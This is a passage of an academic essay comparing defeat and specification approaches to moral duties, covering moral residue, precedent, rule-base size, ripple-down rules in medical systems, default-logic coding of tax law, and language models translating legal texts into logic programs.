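Some legal philosophers, following Joseph Raz, think precedents work by exclusion. On this view, the court in the crocodile case gave later courts a reason not to rely on the leash at all when the animal poses a risk, rather than ranking the risk above the leash. Excluding a reason differs from outranking it in the same way that undercutting a duty differs from overriding it. *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* (Mullins 2020) shows that this model, too, allows courts to make the same decisions as a model that ranks reasons.

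The two models permit the same decisions in a simple setting, but they disagree once judges may also use their own judgement about how much each reason matters. Suppose a judge thinks a leash is more important than the risk. If the precedent only ranks the reasons, her own ranking conflicts with it, and she needs some way to decide between them. If the precedent excludes the leash, her view of its importance makes no difference.

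Mullins's later article raises a problem for the equivalence between refining rules and ranking reasons. Suppose the court ruled for the owner of the assistance dog only because the dog was an assistance animal. A third passenger then wants to bring an unrestrained assistance dog that poses a risk. Since assistance now outranks risk, the court has to rule for this passenger too. To avoid that, it might point out that the earlier dog was on a leash and claim that the earlier decision depended on both facts. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation.

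In practice, judges do rewrite rules to include exceptions. A former English doctrine made employees, rather than their employers, liable for injuring fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided applying it by reading earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

The exceptions in Horty's proof have to cite a reason that is present in the new case and favours the other side, but the third court cites something that is missing. To someone who thinks in terms of rules, the court's reinterpretation still looks like one more exception, because "Assistance animals may fly unless they are unrestrained" is narrower than the original rule and would still let the dog in the second case fly.

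When the second court distinguished the crocodile case, it added the priority of assistance over risk. If the third court reinterprets the second case, it deletes that priority and leaves only the weaker one, that assistance and restraint together outrank risk. Horty therefore regards such reinterpretation as a disguised overruling of the precedent. Mullins largely agrees but calls it constrained overruling, because the court must still accept the result of the earlier case and can use only reasons that were present in it.

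If courts could reinterpret precedents without limit, they could tie every decision to all the facts that had favoured the winner. A precedent would then bind a later court only if the new case was at least as strong for the same side, and the reasons judges gave would no longer constrain anyone. Mullins suggests that later decisions can make such reinterpretation harder. If another court has already ruled for an owner who had bought a ticket for an unrestrained assistance dog, and gave the same reason as the second court, a court cannot consistently claim that both decisions depended on restraint. Mullins is inclined to treat this as a demand for coherence rather than a strict legal limit.

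This seriously qualifies the equivalence, because people reinterpret their own past decisions too. If you once broke a promise so that you could look after a sick neighbour, you might later say that you did it only because she lived alone. This seems a harmless refinement when treated as an exception to a rule, but when treated as a change to your priorities, it withdraws something you had previously accepted.

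### What the equivalences take for granted

These proofs assume that someone has already listed the relevant features. Antoniou and colleagues begin with a finite set of rules and prove that the rewritten rules give the same conclusions as the originals about statements in the original language. In the model of precedent that Mullins sets out, every relevant fact belongs to a fixed list and always favours the same side. The model therefore excludes features that favour different sides in different cases, such as pleasure in Dancy's example of the sadist. One could list sadistic pleasure as a separate item, but only after noticing that it matters.

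Changing the list can change the result. If "unrestrained" were added as a reason for the airline, the third court would be distinguishing the second case in the ordinary way. Mullins doubts that this always works. If nobody knows whether the dog was on a leash, it is a substantial assumption to treat the lack of evidence as proof that it was not. Also, the absence of a reason for one side need not favour the other. In a dispute over trade secrets, evidence that the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant.

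Facts that come in degrees raise a similar difficulty. Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* (2020) that when he extended the ranking model to such facts, it became equivalent to the weaker model, on which a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong. He had to modify the ranking model to keep the two distinct. An equivalence proved for facts that are simply present or absent may therefore not hold for matters of degree, such as how ill she is or how much your friend depends on the visit.

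The equivalences also don't help with exceptions that nobody has foreseen. Suppose you have promised to visit your friend, and you learn that you are carrying an infection that could kill her. None of the ten overriding rules mentions infection, so the original rules imply that you should go. The 64 translated rules imply the same, because the translation preserves mistaken conclusions as well as correct ones. So do the 11 strict rules, once you have confirmed that none of the ten listed circumstances holds. If someone adds a rule about infection, you can translate the enlarged set, but you can't use the theorem to work out which rule to add. A court would likewise have to recognise that infection is a reason not to visit before it could write an exception or change a ranking.

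In Wright's program, a rule is defeated only when another rule gives a different verdict, even though Wright's general clause, "unless this law is qualified", seems to leave room for such a case. Because the program must give a ruling, it would tell you to go if it contained the promise rule and nothing about infection. Holton's "That's it" clause does cover the infection, but a program can check only the rules that someone has given it.

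## What is left of a duty when an exception applies?

In Hart's promise case, you stay with the sick person while your friend spends the evening waiting for you. You made the right choice, but most people would still say you owe her an explanation, and perhaps amends if she had cooked for you. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what you still owe after justifiably not following a duty.

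The defeat approach seems to explain better why you owe your friend something when you miss a visit you promised, because the promise still counted even though something else outweighed it. On the specification approach, you never had a duty to visit in these circumstances, so it is hard to see what you have to explain.

Philosophers have mostly debated what is left of a duty when an exception applies in terms of rights. If you promise a friend that you'll visit, you owe her the visit and she has a right to it, so much of what they say about rights also applies to promises.

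### The argument from residue

Thomson (1976), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, distinguishes between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe someone's right if you do something they have a right that you not do. You violate it if you also act wrongly or unjustly in doing so.

In Thomson's example, a child will die unless he gets some protein quickly. The only food available is steak in a locked freezer on a rich neighbour's porch, and nobody can reach the neighbour. Thomson thinks you may break in and take a steak, but must pay for the steak and the damage afterwards. She thinks the need for compensation shows conclusively that the neighbour had a right that you not break in. In her terms, you infringed that right but did not violate it, because you were permitted to break in.

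Thomson's opponents think the right had an exception all along. In what she calls moral specification, the neighbour has only a right that nobody break in wrongly. In factual specification, he has a right that nobody break in unless they have a starving child to feed. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes the philosopher Christopher Wellman's version, in which the right exists only while certain conditions hold. On all three versions, you infringed none of the neighbour's rights by breaking in to feed a starving child.

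Applied to the promise, the argument against specification goes like this:

1. You owe your friend an explanation, and perhaps amends, for not visiting.
2. You owe her these only if you failed to do something you had a duty to her to do.
3. So you had a duty to her to visit, and you did not fulfil it.
4. But you were permitted to stay with the sick person.
5. So you can have a duty and yet be permitted not to fulfil it.
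6. On the specification approach, your duty did not cover this case, so you fulfilled every duty you had to her.
7. So the specification approach is mistaken.

Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, draws a similar conclusion from a hunting accident. You have shot yourself, and your companion can get help only by breaking into an empty cabin to use the phone. Brink thinks the two of you owe the cabin's owner an explanation, an apology and compensation for any damage. He sees no satisfactory way to explain these obligations if the owner's right never covered emergencies.

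Line 5 will sound contradictory to anyone who uses "duty" strictly. Shafer-Landau argues in *Specifying Absolute Rights* that having a duty to do something just means that you are forbidden not to do it. If your friend has a right to your visit, then you have a duty to visit, so you may not stay with the sick person. Since you may stay, he concludes that your friend has only a narrower right. A Kantian who accepts that duties cannot collide could avoid the contradiction by replacing "duty" with "ground of obligation" in lines 2, 3 and 5. But they would then have to accept that something short of a duty can leave you owing something, a claim the specifier also needs.

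### Can you owe something without having failed in a duty?

Shafer-Landau rejects line 2. If you fill your car at a petrol station, you owe the owner money, but taking the petrol infringed none of his rights, because his right is that you not take it without paying. Your duty to your friend could have the same form, requiring you to visit or, if someone dangerously ill needs you, to stay and explain. You would then owe her an explanation because the duty includes it, much as the refined norm about trust, modelled on Richardson's method, included telling the other person at once.

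The petrol comparison is imperfect, because the station owner wants you to take the petrol and pay, whereas your friend wanted a visit and didn't offer to accept an explanation instead. Still, the example shows that you can owe a debt without having infringed a right.

Shafer-Landau also argues that infringement cannot fully explain compensation. Suppose you run across someone's lawn to save a child drowning next door. On Thomson's view, you have presumably infringed the lawn owner's rights, but you owe no compensation. Similarly, Schauer points out in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* that the state typically compensates people when it takes their property to build a highway, but not when it justifiably restricts their speech.

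Line 2 does not imply that every unfulfilled duty leaves a debt, so these cases don't refute it. But they show that a defender of line 2 needs another principle to determine which unfulfilled duties leave one. Shafer-Landau replies that specifiers can use that principle too.

Apologies are harder for specifiers to explain than payments. Spafford imagines that a computer glitch sends you an email that appears to give you someone's permission to do something. You act on it, and that person suffers a considerable loss. Spafford thinks you have wronged them without being to blame, that it would be unfair to make you bear the whole loss, and that you should still apologise. People can pay compensation without understanding what they did wrong, but an adequate apology requires that understanding. If you did everything your duty to them required, it is unclear what you would be apologising for.

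A specifier can answer that "I'm sorry I couldn't come" expresses regret rather than admitting fault. You might regret that your friend ate alone even if you had never promised to visit, so regret need not show that you left a duty unfulfilled. But this doesn't explain why you have to ring her when other friends who also stayed at home do not. The obvious explanation is that you had promised to come.

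### Does an added clause explain the residue?

The duty to "visit, or stay and explain" gives the right result, but its second half only states what you owe if you stay. A duty to "visit, or stay and send flowers" would have the same logical form. To account for the residue, a specifier has to say why the duty includes explaining rather than sending flowers.

Shafer-Landau answers that specifiers decide what a right contains by weighing moral considerations against each other. The outweighed considerations remain and can explain why a permissible act still involves a moral loss. He adds that they work exactly as overridden rights do in the rival theory. This defends specification against the charge that it cannot explain residue, but it does so by using the defeat approach's explanation. Your promise explains what you owe because it still matters after the illness outweighs it, while the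 specified duty only states the result of the weighing.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Spafford discusses, argues that when you can no longer fulfil a duty, the reason behind it may survive as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, passengers should pay bus fares partly because this encourages the company to keep providing the service, so someone who forgot to pay has a reason to post a cheque. Spafford objects that every other passenger has the same reason to support the service, so Gardner's account doesn't explain why only the forgetful passenger should post one.

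This objection is weaker for promises. Only you gave your friend your word, so even before the illness, you had a reason to visit her that nobody else had. If that reason was that she was relying on you, telling her what happened is the next best way to respond to it.

A Kantian specifier can instead try to derive the duty to explain by testing a second maxim:

- **C:** An emergency has kept me from keeping a promise.
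- **A:** I say nothing about it.
- **G:** I save myself some trouble.

We can conceive of a world in which nobody explains why they broke a promise, and staying silent would still save people trouble there. But people who rely on promises need to know whether someone who failed to turn up had an emergency or simply didn't care. They could not rationally will that nobody ever explain, so the maxim fails at the fourth step of the universal law test.

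This derivation gives a reason for the added clause without appealing to a defeated duty. On this account, you have a new duty to your friend with its own justification, rather than what is left of an old one. But failure at the fourth step yields only an imperfect duty, whereas your friend seems entitled to an explanation on this occasion. The derivation also doesn't show that you should make amends for the dinner.

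### The defeat approach needs a clause too

Default logic doesn't automatically require you to explain yourself to your friend either. Gomez (2024), in *The Defeasibility of Rights*, a dissertation supervised by Horty, treats a right as a collection of default rules that people can revise. You infringe a right if the facts trigger one of its rules, a stronger rule overrides that rule, and you act against the overridden rule. In the promise case, you therefore infringe your friend's right by staying. But so far the rules imply only that you should stay, and nothing about what you should do afterwards.

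To get compensation in Thomson's freezer case, Gomez adds another default rule: if you infringe or violate someone's property right, pay compensation. Gomez holds that what looks like residue is simply the conclusion of such a rule. Because it is a default rule, the case has three possible outcomes:

- **You owe compensation:** Nothing defeats the rule.
- **You cannot afford to pay:** Another consideration overrides the rule.
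- **The emergency cancels the debt:** Necessity excludes the rule. In the United States, officials who destroy property to prevent a public disaster similarly owe its owner nothing.

So both approaches need an extra clause, but the clauses depend on different information. A specifier might write, "If you promised to do something and didn't do it, explain why." This works for your friend, but it also requires you to explain yourself to the hospital swindler, since you didn't pay him. To avoid this, the specifier has to separate exceptions that leave you owing something, such as illness, from those that don't, such as fraud or a release from your friend. Testing a maxim of silence for each exception could help, because you can easily will that nobody explain themselves to swindlers.

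Default logic distinguishes overriding a rule from excluding it while working out what you should do. The care rule overrides the promise rule, while the fraud rule excludes the payment rule. A programmer can therefore write one rule, "if another rule overrides a promise, explain", that will apply to your friend but not to the swindler. It will also apply if someone later adds another kind of emergency that overrides promises.

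The premise of a default rule has to be a statement in the language of Horty's logic, but "overridden" is a status that the logic assigns to a rule, so the explanation rule cannot use it directly as a premise. The programmer has to either apply the explanation rule in a second pass, after the machine has reached its verdict, or extend the language so that a rule's premise can include whether another rule has been overridden.

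### Do you have to know the verdict before writing the rule?

Thomson also argues that specified rights cannot explain why an act is permissible. Suppose an aggressor is driving a tank at you, and you can save your life only by blowing up the tank, which will kill him. Most people think you may do so. On moral specification, the reason is that he has only a right not to be killed wrongly, and you are not killing him wrongly. But this assumes that killing him is not wrong, which is what it was supposed to explain.

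On factual specification, the tank driver has a right not to be killed unless he is trying to kill someone who has every reason to believe that killing him is the only way to survive. Thomson then supposes that the driver is hallucinating and believes he is defending his family, or that he has strapped a baby to the front of the tank. In another case, a trolley's brakes fail, and the trolley's driver can avoid killing five workmen only by turning onto a track where there is one. If we think these killings are permissible too, we have to add more conditions to the right. But if we have to decide which killings are permissible before we know what the right contains, we can't use the right to explain why they are permissible.

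Brink quotes the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who accepts that rights are conclusions and writes that "people argue toward rights, not from them". Brink thinks that if rights are conclusions, citing a right to support a verdict is circular. He adds that a right with all its "fine print" would be too complicated to be very useful in political debate or education.

Shafer-Landau answers that a specified right can explain a verdict in the usual way, because the right and the facts together entail it. He says the exceptions could be few and general, and that changing them after a hard case is no more suspicious than revising any other moral principle. He also turns the objection against rights that can be overridden, since knowing that your friend has such a right doesn't tell you whether to visit her, while knowing the full content of a specified right does.

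Thomson herself raises a similar problem for the defeat approach. If "the aggressor's right is overridden" only means that you may infringe it, the explanation is again circular. If it means that you have a more stringent right, we need an independent account of what makes one right more stringent than another. She doesn't deny that someone could give such an account, but she finds the obvious candidates ad hoc.

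The circularity objection is strongest for the case that prompted the exception. If you add a condition about illness because you have already decided to stay, that condition can't show that you were right to stay. It can still guide the next person who has to choose between keeping a promise and caring for a patient. The same is true of a priority ordering. A Kantian specifier can add that the universal law test independently justifies the more specific maxim, though in Hart's case the test only weakly supports a duty to stay.

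### Two traces of the promise case

Suppose a machine advised you to stay, and your friend asks why. Someone could answer her from the machine's trace, a record of the rules it used. With strict rules and built-in exceptions, the trace might look like this:

1. **Facts:** You promised to visit. Someone is dangerously ill and would otherwise go without care.
2. **Visit if you promised and nobody is dangerously ill and without care:** Does not apply, because someone is.
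3. **Stay if someone is dangerously ill and without care:** Applies.
4. **Verdict:** Stay.
5. **Explain if you promised and an illness kept you away:** Applies, so explain.

With default rules, it might look like this:

1. **Facts:** The same, and you can't do both.
2. **Promise rule:** Triggered. The promise is a reason to visit.
3. **Care rule:** Triggered. The illness is a reason to stay.
4. **Priority:** The care rule overrides the promise rule.
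5. **Verdict:** Stay.
6. **Explanation rule:** Another rule overrode a promise, so explain.

The first trace shows only that a condition for visiting was missing, not that the promise counted in favour of visiting. A programmer could have the machine report that the first rule would have applied but for the illness, making the two traces more alike. But in the swindler's case, the same kind of report would read "would have applied but for the fraud", although you owe him nothing. In a default system, the trace would show that the fraud rule had excluded the payment rule, and the explanation rule would not apply.

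Neither trace includes a reason for putting care before the promise. A programmer could provide one by adding the results of the universal law test to the first trace, or Horty's rule about irreversible harm to the second.

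## Which approach keeps a machine's rule base manageable?

A machine that advises people about promises needs rules for many more cases than Hart's. How manageable its rule base is depends on four things: the number of rules, the time the machine takes to reach a verdict, the work of finding out the facts on which a verdict depends, and the work of changing rules that turn out to be wrong. An approach can do well on one of these and badly on another.

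### How many rules does one duty need?

Ten overriding circumstances took only 11 strict rules in the earlier comparison, because each circumstance counted as a single condition. Most exceptions are more complicated. Hart's exception already has two conditions, that someone is dangerously ill and that they would otherwise go without care. Suppose a second exception applies if you are infectious and your friend is not immune. You should visit only if neither exception applies, and each fails to apply as soon as one of its conditions is false. If a rule can join conditions only with "and", you need four rules:

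1. If you promised, nobody is dangerously ill and you are not infectious, visit.
2. If you promised, nobody is dangerously ill and your friend is immune, visit.
3. If you promised, anyone who is ill has other care and you are not infectious, visit.
4. If you promised, anyone who is ill has other care and your friend is immune, visit.

Each further exception doubles the number of rules for visiting, because every existing one splits into two, one for each way the new exception can fail to apply. Ten exceptions therefore require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules for visiting, plus ten rules for when not to visit. The defeat approach needs 11 default rules and 10 priorities.

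No cleverer choice of strict rules avoids this. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the two conditions of exception i.

1. Take all the situations in which you promised and exactly one condition of each exception holds. There are 2¹⁰ of them, and you should visit in every one.
2. A correct strict rule for visiting has to exclude every exception, so for each i it must include ¬Aᵢ or ¬Bᵢ.
3. Only one of ¬Aᵢ and ¬Bᵢ is true in any of these situations, so a rule that applies there must include the true one and leave out the other.
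4. So no rule applies in two of these situations, and you need at least 1,024 rules.

With three conditions per exception, the number would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049. But these totals depend on what a rule may contain. If it may also contain "or", one very long rule is enough. A programmer can also add a new term, E, meaning that you are excused from the promise. With P for the promise and V for the visit, as before, the rules become:

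- (Aᵢ ∧ Bᵢ) → E, for each of the ten exceptions
- (P ∧ ¬E) → V
- E → ¬V

There are only 12 of these, about as many as on the defeat approach. However, the first ten can show that you are excused (E) but not that you aren't (¬E). The programmer can let the machine assume ¬E whenever it cannot derive E, but this brings back nonmonotonic reasoning. Or the programmer can add a statement that the ten exceptions are the only ones. The machine can then derive ¬E, but only after establishing that each exception has at least one false condition.

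| Form | Rules | Priorities | What you must know to conclude that you should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, conditions joined by "and" | 1,034 | 0 | That you promised, and one false condition for each exception |
| "Excused" defined by a complete list | 12, plus the statement that the list is complete | 0 | The same |
| "Not excused" assumed unless shown otherwise | 12 | 0 | That you promised |
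| Default rules | 11 | 10 | That you promised |

A new term can therefore reduce the number of rules on either approach, but it doesn't reduce the number of facts you need unless the reasoning becomes nonmonotonic.

Default rules need especially few priorities here because all ten exceptions lead to the same conclusion, that you should not visit, so nobody has to rank them against each other. If 11 duties required 11 incompatible acts, a programmer would have to rank 55 pairs. One ordered list could settle all 55, but only if every duty had a fixed rank. In the Andersons' medical example, autonomy had no fixed rank. Antoniou and colleagues proved that a programmer can remove the priorities altogether, but this takes more rules.

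### How long does a verdict take?

Reasoning in Reiter's default logic can be very slow, because the machine has to guess a set of conclusions before checking it. Forty default rules can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, more than a trillion, and checking each combination for consistency may require its own search. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, for statements without "all" or "some", deciding whether a conclusion belongs to every extension is among the hardest problems in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than ordinary deduction. This result is for the worst case, and programs often do much better on the rules people actually write.

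Defeasible logic, the relative of default logic that Antoniou and colleagues used, avoids the guessing. The machine settles one statement at a time and leaves ties undecided. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that, for rules without variables, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base. In tests he and several colleagues published that year, their programs handled up to hundreds of thousands of rules.

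A computer can apply strict rules of the "and" form in linear time too, so the difference between 1,034 rules and 11 hardly affects its speed. But with thirty exceptions, the strict version would need more than a billion rules, and just storing them would be a problem.

Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* that variables make defeasible logic slower. Before the machine concludes that you should visit, it has to prove that each opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one. Suppose one opposing rule requires you to stay if anyone is dangerously ill and without care. The machine then has to prove, for each person in its records, that they don't trigger the rule. With N individuals and a rule that has k variables missing from its conclusion, the machine has Nᵏ versions to check. For 100,000 individuals and three such variables,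 that is 10¹⁵ versions.

So although you need to know only about the promise, the machine may have to search a great deal. Maher and colleagues designed a defeasible logic that uses only what the machine has proved and never requires a proof that something cannot be proved. They ran it in parallel on up to a billion facts. This is encouraging for a machine with records of many people and promises, though the experiment tested the logic on more facts rather than more moral rules.

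### What does the universal law test add?

All these figures are for rules that somebody has already written. A Kantian machine that takes the specification approach also has to run the universal law test on each new maxim, which may take much longer than applying a stored rule. Singh's version of the test uses higher-order logic, in which no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. The maxim is prohibited if the search finds a proof, but while the search is still running, the machine can't tell whether the maxim is prohibited.

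Singh's approach treats the lack of a derivation as permission, so someone has to decide when the machine should stop looking for one. A machine with a short time limit or a slow processor will permit more than a machine with the same facts and more time or a faster processor.

The number of maxims can also be large, because the twenty conditions in the ten exceptions can be true or false in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, each of which gives a different maxim for the same act and goal. The machine does not have to test them all. Under Singh's definitions, adding a circumstance cannot make a passing maxim fail, so once a broad maxim passes, the machine can permit every narrower version with the same act and goal. It has to test narrower versions only when the broad maxim fails.

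The machine has to recheck these stored verdicts when the background facts change. A new fact can end a permission, so each time someone adds a fact, the machine has to retest every maxim it has permitted. When someone deletes a false fact, the machine has to retest every prohibition whose proof used it. People will add and delete facts fairly often, because many of the facts concern how people behave, such as when lenders trust borrowers.

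The defeat approach avoids these tests only if the priorities come from something other than the universal law test. Deriving them from that test takes two tests per conflict, so the ten exceptions to a promise would need 20 tests, and 11 duties that all conflict with each other would need 110.

### What happened to the Garvan thyroid system?

The best evidence about upkeep comes from medicine. In 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began using Garvan ES-1, a program that added clinical comments to thyroid laboratory reports to help general practitioners. It was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year (Gaines and Compton, *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*).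 By then it had become difficult to maintain, because a small change to one rule could have large effects on cases that other rules handled.

Compton and Jansen traced the problem to the way experts explain their decisions. Experts justify a conclusion rather than describe how they reached it, and the justification varies with the context in which somebody asks for it. People explain a broken promise in a similar way. If your friend asks why you didn't come, you tell her about the sick person, and you add that nobody else could have helped only if she wonders about that. The answer is adequate for her, but it would leave out a great deal as a general rule.

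The two researchers responded with ripple-down rules. Each rule can have exceptions attached to it, each exception can have exceptions of its own, and the last rule in the chain whose conditions hold gives the verdict. In the original form of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule. Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid system, in which numbers stand for diagnoses:

1. The starting rule gives the verdict that the patient has no thyroid disorder.
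2. An exception gives diagnosis 32 if two measures of thyroid hormone are low.
3. An exception to that rule gives diagnosis 11 if the hormone that stimulates the thyroid is high.
4. A new patient meets all these conditions, so the program gives diagnosis 11, but the expert thinks the right one is 15.
5. The program compares the new patient with the earlier patient whose case led someone to write the rule in line 3. It lists three differences, one of which is that only the new patient is recorded as sick.
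6. The expert picks that difference, and the program attaches a new exception to the rule in line 3, giving diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

The new exception can change the verdict only in cases that the rule in line 3 used to decide, so the expert has to check only those. Under the specification approach, the expert would instead rewrite the rule in line 3 to exclude sick patients. Gaines and Compton point out that the expert would then also have to consider the cases under line 2, the rule to which line 3 is an exception. With more rules, there are more cases to review and more chances of a mistake.

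One could store Hart's case in the same way:

- If you promised to visit, visit.
  - Except: if someone is dangerously ill and would otherwise go without care, stay with them.
    - Except: if the sick person's sister has arrived to take over, visit.

This is a form of the defeat approach, since the promise rule never changes and new facts can reverse the verdict. It doesn't need a separate list of priorities, because an exception always overrides the rule it is attached to.

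### How well have ripple-down rules worked?

The rebuilt thyroid system had about 550 rules, simpler than the old ones, and people could write ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. They already knew the correct answers for the system they were rebuilding, which may explain part of this improvement.

Later systems started with far fewer answers. One of them, PEIRS, generated comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It began with about 200 rules, and a trainee pathologist expanded these to about 2,000 while it was in use. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it, a maintenance problem that no choice of logic would have solved.

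*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives figures for the commercial systems that followed. The users of one rule base wrote 3,000 rules over eight years, spending about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in later years. The largest rule base in use has about 16,000 rules. Richards reports that an expert takes about a minute on average to write a rule, however many rules the system already has. These results are impressive, but many of the figures come from people involved in the method. Paul Compton, one of its inventors, holds a small number of shares in the company that sells it.

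Ripple-down rules can repeat the same information in several places. If illness excuses people from both visiting and repaying loans on time, each duty needs its own exception. In a version that can give several verdicts on one case, a mistake may need correcting on more than one branch. Richards thinks this seldom matters much, since experts usually arrive at a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and commercial programs can copy a correction automatically.

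A programmer could avoid the repetition by defining a term such as "excused" once and using it everywhere. In a variant called nested ripple-down rules, one set of rules can define a concept that others use. But Richards notes that changing one concept can then change others, which makes the knowledge base harder to keep consistent. So although "excused" reduced 1,034 rules to 12, it would make some later corrections harder, because a new excuse meant for visits might also excuse people from repaying loans.

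### General rules or narrow ones?

The program Induct can learn ripple-down rules from past cases without an expert. At each step it chooses between a broad rule that will need many exceptions and a narrow one that will need few. This choice affects the number of rules and conditions, but Gaines and Compton observe that it doesn't necessarily affect the accuracy of the finished system. They compare the choice to a difference in how human experts might present what they know.

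To choose a condition, Induct calculates how likely it is that picking cases at random would do equally well. Let p be the share of all cases in which the conclusion is correct. If a proposed rule selects s cases and is right about c of them, the probability is:

r = Σᵢ₌꜀ˢ (s choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ

The lower r is, the better the condition. Suppose half the broken promises in a database were justified. If ten were broken by people who were nursing someone, and all ten were justified, r = 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If only one was broken by someone named John Doe, and it was justified, r = 0.5, so Induct would choose the condition about nursing. This gives a machine some protection against gerrymandered exceptions, but it could also make the machine pass over a good exception that had come up only once.

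Human experts have no such protection. They must choose a condition that separates the new case from the old ones, but the condition doesn't have to be relevant. A pathologist can use medical knowledge to choose well, and can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. Someone writing moral exceptions has less to guide the choice. Kant's complaint about legislators who collect exceptions case by case would apply to this method too.

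Unforeseen exceptions also remain a problem, but a machine can sometimes warn people about them. Richards describes an addition to the method that records the range of values seen with each conclusion and alerts the expert when a new case falls outside that range. If you were infectious, such a machine could report that it had never before recommended a visit by an infectious person, but only if somebody had included infection among the facts it records. It would also need a way to ignore unusual features that don't matter. In the medical tests, people had to add filters to prevent checks such as whether a male patient was ovulating.

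### Why do people code tax law as defaults?

Legislatures often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Section 163 of the United States Internal Revenue Code first allows a deduction for all interest paid on debts. A later subsection denies individuals the deduction for personal interest, but doesn't count certain mortgage interest as personal. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky argued in 2017 that default logic represents this kind of statute better than standard logic does.

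One advantage is that each piece of code can correspond to a piece of the statute. If Congress changes the exception for mortgages, a programmer can change the matching rule and leave the general one alone. If the programmer had combined all three provisions into a single strict rule, they would have to rewrite it whenever any of the provisions was amended.

In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko published Catala, a programming language for law built on the same idea. A programmer can mark one definition as an exception to another, and the program uses the general definition only if no exception applies. If two unranked exceptions apply at once, the program reports an error instead of choosing between them, much as Wright wants a machine to refer conflicts to an authority. When the three researchers coded the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in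 the official implementation.

The disadvantage is that you cannot safely read a default rule by itself. Someone who read only the opening of section 163 would think credit card interest was deductible. That sentence doesn't point to the exception, and in a large rule base the exception or priority that defeats a rule may be thousands of lines away. A strict rule with its exceptions written in can be very long, but it is complete within the rule base, so an auditor can read it without searching for anything that might defeat it.

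A programmer could answer this objection by having the machine print any default rule together with everything in the rule base that can currently defeat it. The printout would look much like a rule produced by the specification approach, but the machine would still reason with the shorter rules. It would need to print a new version whenever someone added an exception.

### Can language models write the rules?

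Translating a long text into default rules takes people a great deal of work, and language models may be able to do much of it. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, describe a system that decides whether a statement follows from a text such as a contract or a tax code. It works as follows:

1. A language model selects the provisions that bear on the statement.
2. It lists how those provisions are related, the facts of the case and the questions that need answers.
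3. It translates this material into a program for ErgoAI, a reasoning system that supports default rules and priorities.
4. A script corrects common errors of syntax. ErgoAI then compiles the program, and the system discards any rule that does not compile and runs the questions.
5. A language model reads the remaining program, any answers and the lists from line 2, and decides whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither.

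The language model therefore gives the final verdict, and the logic serves as evidence.

Nananukul and colleagues tested this on 1,610 statements about contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Because newer models handled the existing test statements easily, they used GPT-4o to rewrite statements using negations, conditionals and "unless" clauses. With simple prompting, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judged 90.2% of the original contract statements correctly but only 62.7% of the harder set.

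The table gives results for Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six language models in the study, and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), one of the newest. "Best prompt" is the model's highest score across the four ordinary prompting methods.

| Test | Mistral, best prompt | Mistral, full system | DeepSeek, best prompt | DeepSeek, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 45.2% | 53.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
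| Tax law | 65.1% | 72.4% | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| Clinical trials | 63.5% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Dungeons & Dragons | 73.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% | 95.3% |

Across all six models, the full system beat the best prompt in 20 of 24 comparisons, with an average lead of about 2.9 percentage points over all 24. The logic program contributed more than the lists of relations and facts. Compared with prompting the model to reason step by step, the program alone raised accuracy by 2.4% in relative terms, the lists alone by 0.5%, and both together by 7.4%. But the system helped least with exceptions. Its largest gain over the best prompt was 13.2% for conditionals but only 5.5% for "unless" statements, and it did slightly worse than the best prompt on "unless" statements about contracts.

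Two of the sample programs that Nananukul and colleagues print contain serious mistakes. One is meant to represent a tax code clause about stepparents, but its rule applies if Alice is Charlie's child and Bob is Charlie's sibling, which would make Bob her uncle. The program also has a default that mentions all three people by name and an exception that applies whenever Bob is Charlie's sibling. Since the default also requires Bob to be Charlie's sibling, the exception always defeats it.

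The other program concerns a Dungeons & Dragons rule that a player can't willingly end a move in another creature's space. The system had to judge the statement that a character, Nyssa, may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is 0. Its program contains a rule that lets any creature with a speed above 0 end its move there. The model apparently copied the statement it was meant to check into the rules and left out the prohibition.

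A compiler cannot detect either mistake, because both programs can be grammatical and still misrepresent their sources. Newer language models probably make fewer of these errors, but somebody still has to compare the rules with the text.

Discarding rules that don't compile is riskier on the defeat approach than on the specification approach. If a strict rule with a built-in exception fails to compile, the machine loses the whole rule and may have no verdict. If a separate exception fails to compile, the general rule still applies, even where the exception should have defeated it. Without its care rule, for example, the machine's verdict would be that you should leave the sick person and keep your promise, and nobody could tell from its trace that a rule was missing. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarding rules may remove important information, so they give the language model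 the remaining program as well as the answers.

Their system also writes a new program for each question, so no one has to maintain a rule base, but the machine might apply one exception to your promise and a different one to someone else's. A programmer could instead store the rules that a language model proposes and attach each new exception to an existing rule, as in ripple-down rules. Before accepting an exception, the machine could then show a person which past verdicts the exception would change.
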